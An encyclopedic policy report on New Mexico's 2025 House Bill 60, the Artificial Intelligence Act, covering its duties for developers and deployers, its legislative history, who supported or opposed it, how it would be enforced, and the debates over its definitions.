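# Support for and opposition to New Mexico's House Bill 60, the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025

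## The bill and who took a side on it

House Bill 60 (HB 60), the Artificial Intelligence Act, was a bill in New Mexico's 2025 regular legislative session. It addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care. Representative Christine Chandler, a Democrat from Los Alamos, sponsored it. Two committees of the state House of Representatives approved it, the second after rewriting it, but the full House held no recorded vote before the session closed on 22 March 2025, and the bill died. Consumer and privacy groups supported it. Business and technology associations wrote to oppose the bill or its wording, and several state agencies commented on what it would require of them.

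Chandler told The Daily Lobo, in *Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature* (2025), that algorithms can carry bias and inaccurate information into decisions about people, and that she wanted to limit the damage. She said HB 60 was not "a message bill", meaning one that a legislator files to make a point. The newspaper cited Amazon's hiring tool, which, according to a 2018 report in The Guardian, often rejected résumés with women's names or the names of women's colleges. Consumer Reports' letter of support, *House Bill 60* (2025), described a résumé-screening program whose two best predictors of job performance were having played high-school lacrosse and being named Jared.

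### What developers and deployers would have had to do

HB 60 split its duties between developers, who make or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, who use a high-risk AI system to make consequential decisions. The New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the bill as Chandler filed it in January, defines a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a resident's access to, or terms of, education, employment, finance, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system is high-risk if it makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one, apart from listed exclusions. The bill addresses algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact, on a protected ground such as race or disability, that results from using an AI system.

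If a New Mexico employer scores job applications with software it has bought, the software's maker is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Both have duties that begin long before anyone applies. Each owes a duty of care, which means using reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer must also give the employer documentation on the system's intended uses, training data, known limitations and tests for bias. The employer must run a risk management programme and complete an annual impact assessment, a written review of the system's uses, data, performance and discrimination risks.

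Before the software scores the application, the employer must tell the applicant directly that an AI system will make the decision or be a substantial factor in it. The notice must also explain the system's purpose and say whom to contact. If the employer then rejects the applicant, it must state the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, and the source and type of data the system processed. The applicant can correct wrong personal data, such as the dates of a past job, and can appeal. The appeal must allow for human review "if technically feasible", but the bill sets no deadline for deciding it. The employer must provide all of this information in plain language and in every language it ordinarily uses to inform consumers.

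If the employer discovered that the software had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had at most ninety days to notify the state Department of Justice, the attorney general's office. The department had until 1 January 2027 to write rules for the act. Once the rules were written, the department could enforce the act, and the applicant could sue over a violation under a private right of action, which lets affected people, and not only the state, go to court.

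The Judiciary Committee's rewrite, the New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (2025), kept this sequence of notice, reasons, correction and appeal almost word for word. Its larger changes were to redefine "AI system", name public entities as deployers, and put a time limit on the affirmative defence, which would let a company escape liability in a case brought by the state if it proved certain facts.

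HB 60 was modeled on Colorado's 2024 Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence act. Hilla's *Fiscal Impact Report* (2025), the Legislative Finance Committee staff's analysis of the bill's cost and issues, called it "closely aligned" with Colorado's law. Both focus on consequential decisions and algorithmic discrimination. *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* (2025), an article from the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), an advocacy group that supported the bill, described HB 60 as a strengthened version of the Colorado act. The Electronic Transactions Association, the payments industry's trade body, noted in *ETA Concerns With HB 60* (2025) that Colorado's law, unlike HB 60, gives individuals no right to sue, a difference that mattered a good deal to business.

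### From filing to the end of the session

Chandler filed the bill on 9 January 2025, before the session opened, with Representatives Andrea Romero, Debra M. Sariñana and Linda M. Trujillo as co-sponsors. The tracking service BillTrack50 (2025) also lists Heather Berghmans, whose name is not on the introduced bill. On 22 January the House referred HB 60 to the Consumer and Public Affairs Committee and then the Judiciary Committee, according to the action list in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

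Consumer and Public Affairs, the first committee to vote on the bill, approved it 4–1, according to the official committee report of 30 January (New Mexico Legislature, 2025). Ferrary, Romero, Rubio and Thomson voted for it, Block voted against it, and Lord was absent. TCAI reported the vote as 5–1, but that would have required Lord to be present and vote yes.

The Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 24 February, with Chandler herself in the chair, and approved the substitute 8–3. The roll call from the New Mexico Legislature (2025) is as follows:

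- **For:** Abeyta, Chandler, Hochman-Vigil, A. Martinez, J. Martínez, McQueen, A. Romero and Szczepanski.
- **Against:** N. Chavez, Hall and Reeb.

The committee replaced HB 60 with a substitute by formally recommending "do not pass" for the original and "do pass" for the new version. Chandler voted for the substitute, so there is little reason to think the committee forced a hostile rewrite on her.

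The House recorded the Judiciary report on 25 February, and supporters expected a floor vote next. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) wrote that day that the bill would go to the House floor, and TCAI's *In the news* carried a headline to the same effect. The record shows no floor vote. FastDemocracy lists "Action Postponed Indefinitely" under 25 February, which is probably an end-of-session label that the tracker attached to the last dated action rather than a sign that the House shelved the bill that day. Open States (2025), another tracker, lists the same phrase for a different House bill that the Judiciary Committee also replaced with a substitute that week, but dates it 3 June, long after the session. The legislature's staff were also still working on HB 60, since the fiscal impact report on the substitute is dated 26 February.

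HB 60 died in the House, as the news outlet Source New Mexico (2025) correctly reported. Citizen Portal's *Legislators and experts debate AI risks, deepfakes and possible state regulatory approaches* (2025), a machine-written summary of a July 2025 hearing, instead reports Chandler as saying that the bill cleared its House committees but "stalled on the Senate floor". That cannot be right, because the bill never passed the House and BillTrack50 shows no crossing to the Senate. LegiPlex's *New Mexico House Bill HB60* (2025) lists no companion bill, so there was no Senate version to confuse it with.

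It is less clear why the bill died there. Chandler told Source New Mexico in December 2025 that "the forces were out and about to try to squash that", and said she meant "Big Tech". Trade associations had written to the first committee in January. But no known document shows who lobbied whom in the four weeks between the Judiciary report and the end of the session, and the record would look the same if there had simply not been enough floor time.

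At the July hearing, Chandler argued that the state had to act because federal regulation seemed unlikely, while Senator William Soules preferred to fund an agency that could adapt (DeDios, 2025, *Lawmakers debate how, and if, to regulate AI*). Chandler planned a pared-down bill for 2026, and LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026) lists her as the sponsor of that year's House Bill 28, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. HB 28 did not get as far as HB 60 had. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026) lists it as "Not Printed" and postponed indefinitely on 21 January.

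### Letters and witnesses

Seven outside organisations are known to have written or testified about HB 60. Four are trade associations that wrote to the Consumer and Public Affairs Committee on 30 January, the day of its vote. Richards (2025) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and Wilson (2025) for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has about 375 member companies. The Electronic Transactions Association (ETA) sent the longest of the known letters, four pages of requested changes. The Business Software Alliance's letter is known from a short public notice, *BSA Letter to New Mexico House Consumer and Public Affairs Committee* (2025).

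The supporting letters came almost a month later and went to the Judiciary Committee. Consumer Reports wrote first, and two days later Williams (2025) sent *H.B. 60, the New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act* on behalf of EPIC.

| Organisation | Date (2025) | Document | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | 22 February | Letter to Judiciary | Support: "We encourage an 'aye' vote" |
| EPIC (Williams) | 24 February | Letter to Judiciary | Support: "urges the Committee to vote to advance H.B. 60" |
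| Transparency Coalition (TCAI) | Early February | Article | Support: "one of the most promising AI bills of 2025" |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Richards) | 30 January | Letter to Consumer and Public Affairs | "urges the Committee not to pass" HB 60 "as currently drafted" |
| Electronic Transactions Association | 30 January | Letter to Consumer and Public Affairs | Opposition: "our opposition and broad concerns" |
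| SIIA (Wilson) | 30 January | Letter to Consumer and Public Affairs | "serious concerns about the bill as drafted"; no stated opposition |
| Business Software Alliance | 30 January | Public notice of a letter to Consumer and Public Affairs | Unknown; the notice contains no position for or against |

Views varied among both the three critics and the three supporters. Of the critics, only ETA used the word "opposition". Richards called Chandler's goal "laudable" and asked for more time to review the bill, and Wilson offered help with redrafting. Among the supporters, Consumer Reports and EPIC said they would have preferred a stricter bill that banned algorithmic discrimination outright instead of imposing a duty of care. None of the letters discusses the committee substitute, and there is no later letter to show whether a business group that objected to the bill "as drafted" in January liked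 the February text better or worse.

The oral testimony is thinly documented. According to TCAI, Steve Wimmer, the coalition's technical and policy adviser, and Cris Moore, a computer science professor at the Santa Fe Institute, testified alongside Chandler at the first committee's hearing. Kara Williams, the EPIC law fellow who signed its letter, also testified in support. EPIC does not name the hearing, but the timing suggests it was the Judiciary Committee's on 24 February. All three names come from publications by supporters, who had no reason to list the other side's witnesses, so opponents may well have spoken at either hearing.

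No known document gives a position on HB 60 from a local civil rights group, a local chamber of commerce or TechNet, a trade association whose members include Apple and Google. Many of these groups took sides in the same session on Senate Bill 420, a data privacy bill, according to Source NM's *Big Tech lobbies New Mexico for AG-backed bill*. The New Mexico Immigrant Law Center and Planned Parenthood of the Rocky Mountains spoke for it, while TechNet and the New Mexico and Albuquerque Hispano chambers spoke against it. Those positions may not carry over to HB 60, because the bills differed in subject and remedy. SB 420 would have let consumers recover damages in court, whereas the private right of action in HB 60 covered court orders, declarations and attorney fees.

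### What the agency analyses count as

State agencies also wrote pages of comment on HB 60, much of it critical. Agency staff prepare these analyses at the legislature's request, and the analyses are not positions for or against a bill. In the state Department of Justice's *Agency Bill Analysis*, Mendez (2025) wrote that the analysis "does not represent any official policy or legal position" of the department. Mendez summarised the bill, flagged two drafting problems and foresaw extra work for the department. On the consequences of not enacting the bill, Mendez wrote, "The status quo would persist." The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, did endorse a different bill in the same session, posting a video promoting House Bill 410, a rival to SB 420. No comparable statement about HB 60 is known.

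Sackett (2025), in the Economic Development Department's *Agency Bill Analysis*, warned of new costs for businesses and said companies might avoid the state. These warnings could be mistaken for opposition, but Sackett made no recommendation and left the spaces for alternatives and amendments blank. Hilla drew on comments from eleven bodies, including the courts' administrative office, the Higher Education Department and Sandia National Laboratories. Of these, the Department of Information Technology came closest to taking a side. It proposed exempting state agencies from the act if the legislature gave the department and the Office of Cybersecurity oversight of the agencies' AI use.

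## The duty of care, appeal rights and lawsuits

Supporters argued that laws against discrimination already applied to AI systems but were hard to enforce. Consumer Reports called HB 60 an "essential patch" for New Mexico's civil rights and consumer protection laws. It said cases are difficult to bring because an AI system can be a "black box", which gives an answer without showing how it got there, and because it can replace a human decision-maker, whose intent a court could have examined.

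The letter's best-documented example is a hospital algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals used its risk scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs as a proxy for illness, without using race. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of automatically selected patients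 rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study supports the argument about intent, since the bias came from a proxy that looked reasonable. The researchers could trace the bias only because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and patient outcomes, which outsiders rarely get. But HB 60's paperwork might still have missed it. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs, so a developer that tested only for cost could have documented its test and reported no bias.

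Besides the résumé screener that favoured lacrosse players named Jared, Consumer Reports' letter cited a language test that gave high marks in English for answers in German, and a sepsis predictor "only slightly more accurate than simply flipping a coin". These two examples are weaker support for HB 60 because they show inaccuracy, while the bill's duty of care concerned discrimination.

The coin-flip comparison was also too sweeping. The letter does not name the sepsis product, but the description fits the Epic Sepsis Model, which flags hospital patients at risk of a life-threatening response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.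 Scores in earlier outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so the comparison was fair only for the worst results. The updated version scored 0.82 to 0.92, but at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Cris Moore, the computer scientist who later testified for HB 60, made a broader case for transparency to a legislative committee in 2024. According to NM Political Report, Moore described the argument that AI can be more objective than people, then pointed out that these systems learn from past data and make predictions as if the same patterns will hold. Moore said a judge or caseworker who relies on such a system should know its logic and the kinds of mistakes it makes. HB 60 would have met this only in part, because Moore's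 examples were child protection and release from custody, and neither is on the bill's list of consequential decisions.

According to Hilla, the Higher Education Department warned that residents might miss algorithmic discrimination even with the required notices, and that an investigation might never establish how a black-box system reached its result.

### Reasonable care or a ban

HB 60's duty of care was a rule about conduct rather than results. An employer that properly tested and monitored its résumé-screening software might well have met the duty even if it still unlawfully rejected more women than men. Consumer Reports preferred a ban on selling or using products that cause algorithmic discrimination, and under that ban the employer would have been liable anyway.

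Consumer Reports argued that a ban on discrimination would match existing civil rights laws and avoid confusion over the legal standard. It said a ban would also make clear that "no amount of discrimination is legal", even if a company had been careful. Williams said EPIC also preferred a ban, but gave no reason.

The difference was smaller than it sounds because HB 60 defined algorithmic discrimination as treatment or impact that was already unlawful, and both versions preserved all other legal claims. The rejected women could still have sued under civil rights law, where the employer's reasonable care under HB 60 would not have made the discrimination legal. But they would have had no claim for the discrimination under HB 60 itself, which mattered because the supporters' central argument was that the older claims were hard to prove.

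The Judiciary Committee kept the duty of care but changed the protected grounds. The New Mexico Legislature's text of the substitute adds gender identity and replaces the catch-all "other status protected by state or federal law" with status protected by "the New Mexico Civil Rights Act or federal law". The new wording may have narrowed the definition, because the state has other anti-discrimination laws, such as the Human Rights Act, which a 2024 bill on government AI used to define bias. Bedeaux's (2025) *Bill Analysis* for the Legislative Education Study Committee mistakenly attributes the old wording to the substitute.

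The Electronic Transactions Association thought the duty of care was too demanding. It called "reasonableness" a vague concept and warned that companies would have to predict what their models could do before building them. The warning about prediction has little basis in the introduced bill, which limits the developer's duty to known or foreseeable risks from "intended and contracted uses". The complaint about vagueness is stronger because, although courts apply a standard of reasonable care in ordinary negligence cases, there was no settled practice for testing AI systems for bias. The bill required the state Department of Justice to set standards for deployers' risk management policies. For developers, it relied only on the department's general power to write rules.

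ETA also argued that liability should "flow with the actor and user", and asked for more protection for developers, especially startups. Sandia National Laboratories similarly suggested to Hilla that the user should be liable for the decision. The hospital algorithm is a good counterexample, because its bias came from the developer's decision to predict cost, and a hospital that used the scores as intended would have reproduced it. The committee kept duties on both developers and deployers, but let a deployer state in its impact assessment that it depended on developer information outside its control.

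### Appeals and human review

*The New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act (HB 60) explained in plain language*, a supporters' FAQ, argued that consumers who want to challenge an AI decision should have "the option to appeal to a live human". HB 60 offered less, because it required human review only if this was technically feasible. Neither version of the bill defined technical feasibility or specified who would judge it.

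In the state Health Care Authority's *Agency Bill Analysis*, Curry and Thackaberry (2025) proposed that the bill require human review rather than allow it. They also proposed that a company send notices in the language of the person appealing if the company had used that language before. The committee adopted neither proposal, but it did adopt the authority's suggestion to add hospice care to the definition of health care services, so it had probably seen the analysis and chosen to leave human review optional.

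The committee also narrowed the exception to the right of appeal. The introduced bill let a deployer refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", such as one that would cause a dangerous delay. The substitute let a deployer refuse an appeal only if it might put life or safety at risk.

ETA objected to appeals in general and to human review in particular. It argued that fraudsters could use appeals to manipulate AI models, and that human review was impractical for payments companies because a person cannot do tasks such as determining a credit score. It added that consumers could already appeal lending decisions and correct their data under other laws.

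These objections fit ETA's own industry better than the bill as a whole, which also gave appeal rights to people turned down for jobs, housing and health care. Even in lending, a reviewer could check whether the data belonged to the right person, or whether the stated reason for refusal was true, without recalculating a credit score. Both versions of the bill already exempted efforts to detect or prevent fraud, although the introduced version excluded facial recognition from that exemption. A payments company could have cited the exemption when refusing an appeal from a suspected fraudster, but it would have had to prove that the exemption applied.

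### Enforcement by the state

Both versions of the bill made the state Department of Justice the main enforcer, but they differed in how much opportunity they gave a company to fix a violation. The act would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, six months before the department's deadline for writing the rules.

| Stage | Introduced bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rules | No power to enforce the act yet | The department must give notice and 90 days to cure before suing |
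| First year after the rules | The department can sue; a company has a defence if it finds and cures the violation and follows an approved risk framework | The department can sue; a company has a defence only if it meets five conditions |
| After the first year | Same defence, with no end date | No right to cure and no defence |

As introduced in the New Mexico Legislature, the bill gave companies a fairly generous affirmative defence. A company qualified if it discovered the violation through user feedback, an internal review, or tests designed to make the system fail, then cured the violation and complied with a risk management framework that the department had designated. The bill set no deadline for the cure.

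The substitute joined its five conditions with "and", so a company apparently had to meet all of them:

1. It discovered the violation through testing or an internal review.
2. It reported the violation to the department and cured it within seven days of the violation.
3. It complied with a risk management framework designated by the department.
4. The deployer depended on the developer's documentation to resolve the violation, and had met the related impact assessment requirements.
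5. It proved that reasonable diligence would not have revealed the violation, that the violation was unintentional, and that fewer than 100 consumers were affected.

Read literally, this defence was almost unusable. The seven days ran from the violation, so a company that found a problem in its annual review would usually be too late. The company also had to find the violation through testing or review, yet show that reasonable diligence could not have found it. The documentation condition describes a deployer's situation, so it is unclear whether a developer could ever use the defence. Bedeaux's summary extends that condition to developers, but the bill's text does not.

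The 90-day cure period also has a drafting problem. The substitute requires the department to give notice before suing in the period before the rules exist, but elsewhere it lets the department enforce the act only once they exist. If the department met its deadline for the rules, that earlier period would have lasted no more than six months anyway.

ETA had thanked the first committee for "the opportunity to cure" in the introduced bill, and asked for clearer terms in the "violation letter" and for the thresholds that would set a fine. The introduced bill mentions no such letter and sets no fine of its own. The substitute provided for a detailed notice listing the steps needed to cure, which is close to what ETA wanted, but only for the period before the rules. After that, companies facing action by the state would have been worse off than under the introduced bill, which ETA opposed.

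### Lawsuits by consumers

Both versions gave residents the same right to sue, but only for declarations, court orders and attorney fees. The affirmative defence did not apply to these suits.

ETA wanted only the state to enforce the act. It argued that the data is aggregated, and that an individual would struggle to work out what part their own data had played. This is a good argument about proving discrimination, since a rejected applicant cannot see how the software treated everyone else. HB 60 would also have exempted the impact assessments that companies gave the department from public records requests. But applicants would not need aggregated data to show that they were rejected without reasons or a chance to appeal, so ETA's argument is poor when applied to the act's other duties.

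Only the state can enforce Colorado's law. At the 2024 hearing, Alisa Lauer, chief of staff in the House Majority Leadership Office, told legislators that the law had weak enforcement provisions and relied on companies to report on and assess themselves.

Richards, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote that private rights of action have "a long track record of abuse, particularly against small businesses", but gave no cases or figures. HB 60's remedies offered little incentive for abusive suits because they included no damages, although attorney fees could still give lawyers a reason to sue. Richards also complained that the bill gave too little relief to small businesses acting in good faith. The bill's text supports this complaint, because a firm that found and fixed a violation could use that as a defence against the state but not against a consumer.

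The exposure may also have been larger than the private right of action suggests, because both versions made any violation "an unfair practice" enforceable under the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's general consumer protection law, which does allow damages. Its section on private remedies, reproduced in Justia's *Section 57-12-10* (2019), lets a person who has lost money or property recover actual damages or $100, whichever is greater. For a wilful violation, the court may award up to three times actual damages or $300, whichever is greater. A standard jury instruction, the New Mexico Supreme Court's *13-2506. Damages* (2022), provides for the $100 even if the plaintiff proves no damages. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, according to the statute reproduced in hopb.co's *New Mexico Unfair Practices Act*.

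It is unclear whether consumers could have used this route. The substitute's title mentions consumer suits only for "injunctive or declaratory relief", which suggests that the drafters did not intend damages. But both versions preserved remedies available under other laws, and private suits are an ordinary way to enforce the Unfair Practices Act. In the state Department of Justice's analysis, Mendez read the clause as authorising enforcement under that act but did not address damages.

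The courts have also limited who can sue. Thomson (2019), in *GandyDancer, LLC v. Rock House CGM, LLC*, wrote for the state Supreme Court that the Unfair Practices Act protects consumers and does not let business competitors sue for lost profits. *Vigil v. Taintor* limits the right to sue to buyers of goods or services, according to the case notes in Justia's *2021 New Mexico Statutes* (2021). A rejected job applicant would probably have had no claim to damages, because the applicant bought nothing from the employer. A customer who paid a higher insurance premium because of a discriminatory score would have had a stronger claim.

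Even where damages were available, the Unfair Practices Act gives businesses some protection against mass claims. In a class action, only the named plaintiffs can receive the $100 minimum, and the other members can recover only what they actually lost. A plaintiff who brings a groundless suit, which courts read as one with no arguable basis, must pay the defendant's attorney fees. The greater risk for a business is having to pay a winning plaintiff's fees. In *Atherton v. Gopin*, one of the cases in Justia's notes, the plaintiff recovered $5,200 and the court awarded $39,608.40 in fees. Attorney fees and the link to the Unfair Practices Act therefore support the Chamber's warning more than the court orders HB 60 itself offered, but Richards's letter mentions neither the fees nor the link.

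## Which AI systems the bill covered and whether its terms were too vague

Most of HB 60's duties applied only to high-risk AI systems, so the bill's reach depended on how it defined them. Among supporters, Williams praised the bill's "clear definitions", and Consumer Reports praised its "strong definitions". Wilson, on behalf of SIIA, asked the first committee to refine the definition of a high-risk system and described the definition of "substantial factor" as "very broad".

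State agencies disagreed about what the introduced bill covered. In the Department of Information Technology's *Agency Bill Analysis*, Clack (2025) wrote that the bill's definition of "high-risk" might cover nearly all the generative AI that agencies deploy. The Health Care Authority thought none of its own software was high-risk. Curry and Thackaberry reasoned that this software might "provide information to assist in decision making" but did not make decisions.

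Both readings look wrong. The introduced bill explicitly covered AI output that "assists in making a consequential decision", so the authority's tools could have been high-risk if they influenced decisions about care. Clack's reading was too broad because the definition depended on the decision as well as the technology. A system that only drafted press releases, for example, would not have qualified. Two agencies read the definition very differently, which is good evidence that it was unclear.

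The Judiciary Committee rewrote most of these definitions. No known document explains why, so a change that matches someone's request may not have been a response to it.

### What counted as an AI system

The introduced bill defined an AI system as any "machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The substitute bill narrowed this to systems based on machine learning, meaning statistical models that draw inferences from new data without explicit human instruction. It also covered any system that a developer markets, or describes in its technical documentation, as using AI or machine learning.

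Under the substitute, a program that scored people by fixed rules, such as deducting 20 points for a past eviction, would have been an AI system only if its maker called it one. A company could not have sold a product as AI and then told the state it was something simpler. The introduced bill was less clear about such programs, because it is debatable whether applying a fixed rule counts as inferring.

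The substitute's definition of machine learning is nearly identical to the one in the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a January draft of that state's House Bill 2094. Wilson's letter linked to this draft but recommended its definition of "substantial factor", not its definition of machine learning.

### How much the system had to contribute

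Suppose a New Mexico landlord buys machine-learning software to score rental applicants, then rejects someone partly because of a low score and partly because of a poor reference. Williams's letter links to a Guardian article about a real lawsuit over SafeRent, a tenant-screening product. Both versions of HB 60 and the Virginia draft treat housing decisions as consequential decisions, so coverage would depend on whether the score was a substantial factor in the rejection.

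Under the introduced bill, an AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of "altering, advising or influencing" the outcome, or if the landlord used it as a basis, partial basis or recommendation. The low score meets both tests. The substitute dropped the first test and required that the output be "a basis or partial basis" for the decision. The score still qualifies because a partial basis is enough.

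Wilson proposed the Virginia test, which requires the output to be the "principal basis" for the decision. The Virginia draft defines that phrase as using an output without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". Wilson's letter does not mention this definition. Because the landlord considered the score alongside a reference, the Virginia test would not have covered the rejection, even if the score had mattered most.

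| How the landlord uses the score | Introduced bill | Committee substitute | Virginia draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone below a cut-off | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The landlord approves the software's rejections without thinking about them | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| The landlord weighs the score against references | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The landlord sees the score but decides on other grounds | Possibly covered | Not covered | Not covered |

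The second case is unclear under the Virginia draft because its definition joins the two conditions, human involvement and meaningful consideration, with "or". The definition could cover a decision that lacks either one, or only a decision that lacks both.

Wilson's complaint about breadth is strongest in the last case, where the introduced bill might have imposed duties even though the score made no difference, a problem the substitute fixed. The Virginia test would have gone much further, excluding most decisions in which a person took a real part. One argument for that test is that a careful landlord can overrule a bad score, but a landlord who sees only a number is unlikely to notice that the software scores one group unfairly. Under that test, the applicant would also have had no right under HB 60 to learn that a score existed.

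The substitute also removed "content" from the list of AI outputs that could be a substantial factor, leaving decisions, scores, labels, predictions and recommendations. This may have left some uses of generative AI uncovered. If a hiring manager relied on a chatbot's summary of a job application, the introduced bill would have covered the summary as content. Under the substitute, the applicant would have had to argue that the summary was a recommendation or a label.

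The Virginia legislature passed a version of its bill that kept the "principal basis" language, according to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025, two days after New Mexico's session closed, as Levi and Ridgway reported in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (2025). The Virginia House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to Open States.

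Williams had praised HB 60 for avoiding "many of the loopholes" in similar bills elsewhere. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) described the Virginia bill as "almost meaningless in practice." Industry groups had urged the governor to veto it, arguing it would stifle innovation. Their opposition suggests that the narrower test might not have won HB 60 much business support.

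### Human review and preparatory tasks

Wilson also objected that the high-risk definition lacked exemptions for "sufficient human review" and for a "preparatory task", both of which are in the European Union's AI Act, according to the letter. A preparatory task might be sorting application documents before a person assesses them.

This was only partly right. The phrase "sufficient human review" appears in the introduced bill, in an exclusion for systems that detect patterns in past decisions. Software that checked whether a landlord's refusals had departed from earlier practice could have been excluded, if it was not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without such review. The introduced bill also excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", but it had no exclusion for preparatory tasks and no general exemption for decisions that a person reviewed.

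The substitute removed both exclusions that came closest to Wilson's request. Its list of 17 excluded technologies has only one similar item, for databases, spreadsheets and other tools that do "no more than organize data" the deployer already has. The list also excludes "databases" unconditionally, which makes the limit on databases in the next item pointless. Another exclusion is for "transcription and transition technology", where "transition" is probably a mistake for "translation".

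### Fraud detection

The introduced bill listed 18 excluded technologies, including firewalls, spreadsheets and anti-fraud technology that did not use facial recognition. The exclusions did not apply if a technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The Electronic Transactions Association correctly argued that this clause would "essentially negate the exclusions". A system was high-risk only if it made or substantially affected such a decision, so the list excluded only technologies that were not high-risk anyway.

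The substitute deleted the clause, as ETA had asked. It also dropped the condition about facial recognition, a change ETA had not requested. ETA had wanted companies to be free to use fraud detection without notifying customers, since a notice might help criminals evade it, and the new exclusion would have allowed this. But if a fraud detector wrongly flagged a loan applicant as an impostor, the applicant would have had no right under HB 60 to notice, reasons or an appeal, even if the lender refused the loan solely because of the flag.

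ETA also feared that summaries of training data would show fraudsters how to avoid detection. The introduced bill already let developers withhold trade secrets and information that would create a security risk for them. The substitute also let deployers withhold information that would create a security risk for them.

### Chatbots and their users

Bedeaux pointed out that under the introduced bill, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT might become a high-risk system as soon as one person used it to make a consequential decision. OpenAI and everyone else who used ChatGPT would then have new duties. The bill excluded chatbots with a use policy against discriminatory or harmful content, but the "unless" clause undid that exclusion too. The bill also defined "deploy" as "to use", so a student or teacher using an AI system could have been a deployer. Bedeaux thought this was probably unintended.

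The substitute narrowed the definition of a deployer to anyone who deploys or uses a high-risk system to make a consequential decision affecting a New Mexico consumer. It also excluded chatbots that communicate "solely in spoken or written natural language" to inform, advise or answer consumers, if the consumer has explicitly accepted the deployer's use policy and the chatbot takes no autonomous action without the consumer's intervention. Under the substitute, the policy "may" ban certain content but no longer has to.

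Bedeaux wrote in the analysis of the substitute that this exclusion appeared to exempt systems such as ChatGPT and that the committee had fixed the problem. But the analysis leaves out the exclusion's conditions, which a chatbot would not have met if it also communicated in images or acted on its own.

It is also unclear how the bill would have applied if the landlord had asked ChatGPT whether to accept an applicant. Both versions define a consumer as any resident of New Mexico, which would usually include the landlord. Read literally, the exclusion could therefore have covered a chatbot advising the landlord, leaving the applicant without the right to notice and appeal. A court might have avoided this by reading "consumer" as the person the decision affects, which is how most of the bill uses the word.

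### Schools, financial services and banks

The committee made only one cut to the list of consequential decisions. The introduced bill covered "education enrollment or an educational opportunity", and the substitute covers only enrolment. Bedeaux had warned that "educational opportunity" was undefined and might extend to career counselling, scholarships, school budgets and strategic planning. The analysis of the substitute still includes a question about what the deleted phrase means. Scholarships might still have been covered, because the definition includes decisions about the "cost or terms" of enrolment.

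ETA wanted to remove financial services from the list or replace them with "a consumer lending decision". It argued that the existing term would cover low-risk uses, such as categorising expenses for tax, reading data from forms, matching people with financial experts and recommending credit cards. Most of these examples are weak. Sorting a customer's expenses, for instance, would rarely affect them enough to count as a consequential decision. Recommending credit cards is a better example, because it could steer some customers towards more expensive products. ETA's alternative would also have excluded significant decisions that don't involve lending, such as refusing someone a bank account. The committee kept "a financial or lending service".

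ETA seems to have worked from a different draft. It quoted "a financial service" and "a contributing factor", but the introduced bill has "a financial or lending service" and "a substantial factor". The substitute contains neither of ETA's phrases. ETA also thanked the committee for a "rebuttable presumption", which normally means a court assumes a company took reasonable care until the state proves otherwise. The introduced bill mentions such a presumption but never creates one. Most of ETA's section numbers fit the introduced bill, so it may have used an earlier draft or adapted comments on another state's bill. ETA's main requests still make sense for the introduced bill.

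ETA's last request on coverage was an exemption for banks, copied from Colorado's law. That wording treats a bank as compliant if a regulator examines it under "any published guidance or regulations" that apply to high-risk AI. ETA did not mention that HB 60 already had a stricter bank clause. Under the introduced bill, the regulator's rules had to be at least substantially equivalent to HB 60 and require the bank to audit its systems for discrimination and mitigate any that it caused. The substitute also required those rules to make banks notify consumers about the AI system's role. It extended the clause to regulated service providers, which might have helped some payments companies, but it was further from the Colorado wording than the introduced bill.

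### Measuring bias and explaining decisions

A precise list of covered systems would not have settled how to tell whether a system discriminated. Sandia National Laboratories told Hilla that there were no established best practices for detecting bias, and that the metrics were inconsistent and sometimes conflicted with each other.

Tenant screening shows how metrics can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 10 in the first and 20 in the second would fail to pay rent. A landlord using a perfectly accurate score would reject exactly those 30 people. The score would pass a test for equal accuracy but fail a test for equal rejection rates, and any change that equalised the rates would introduce errors.

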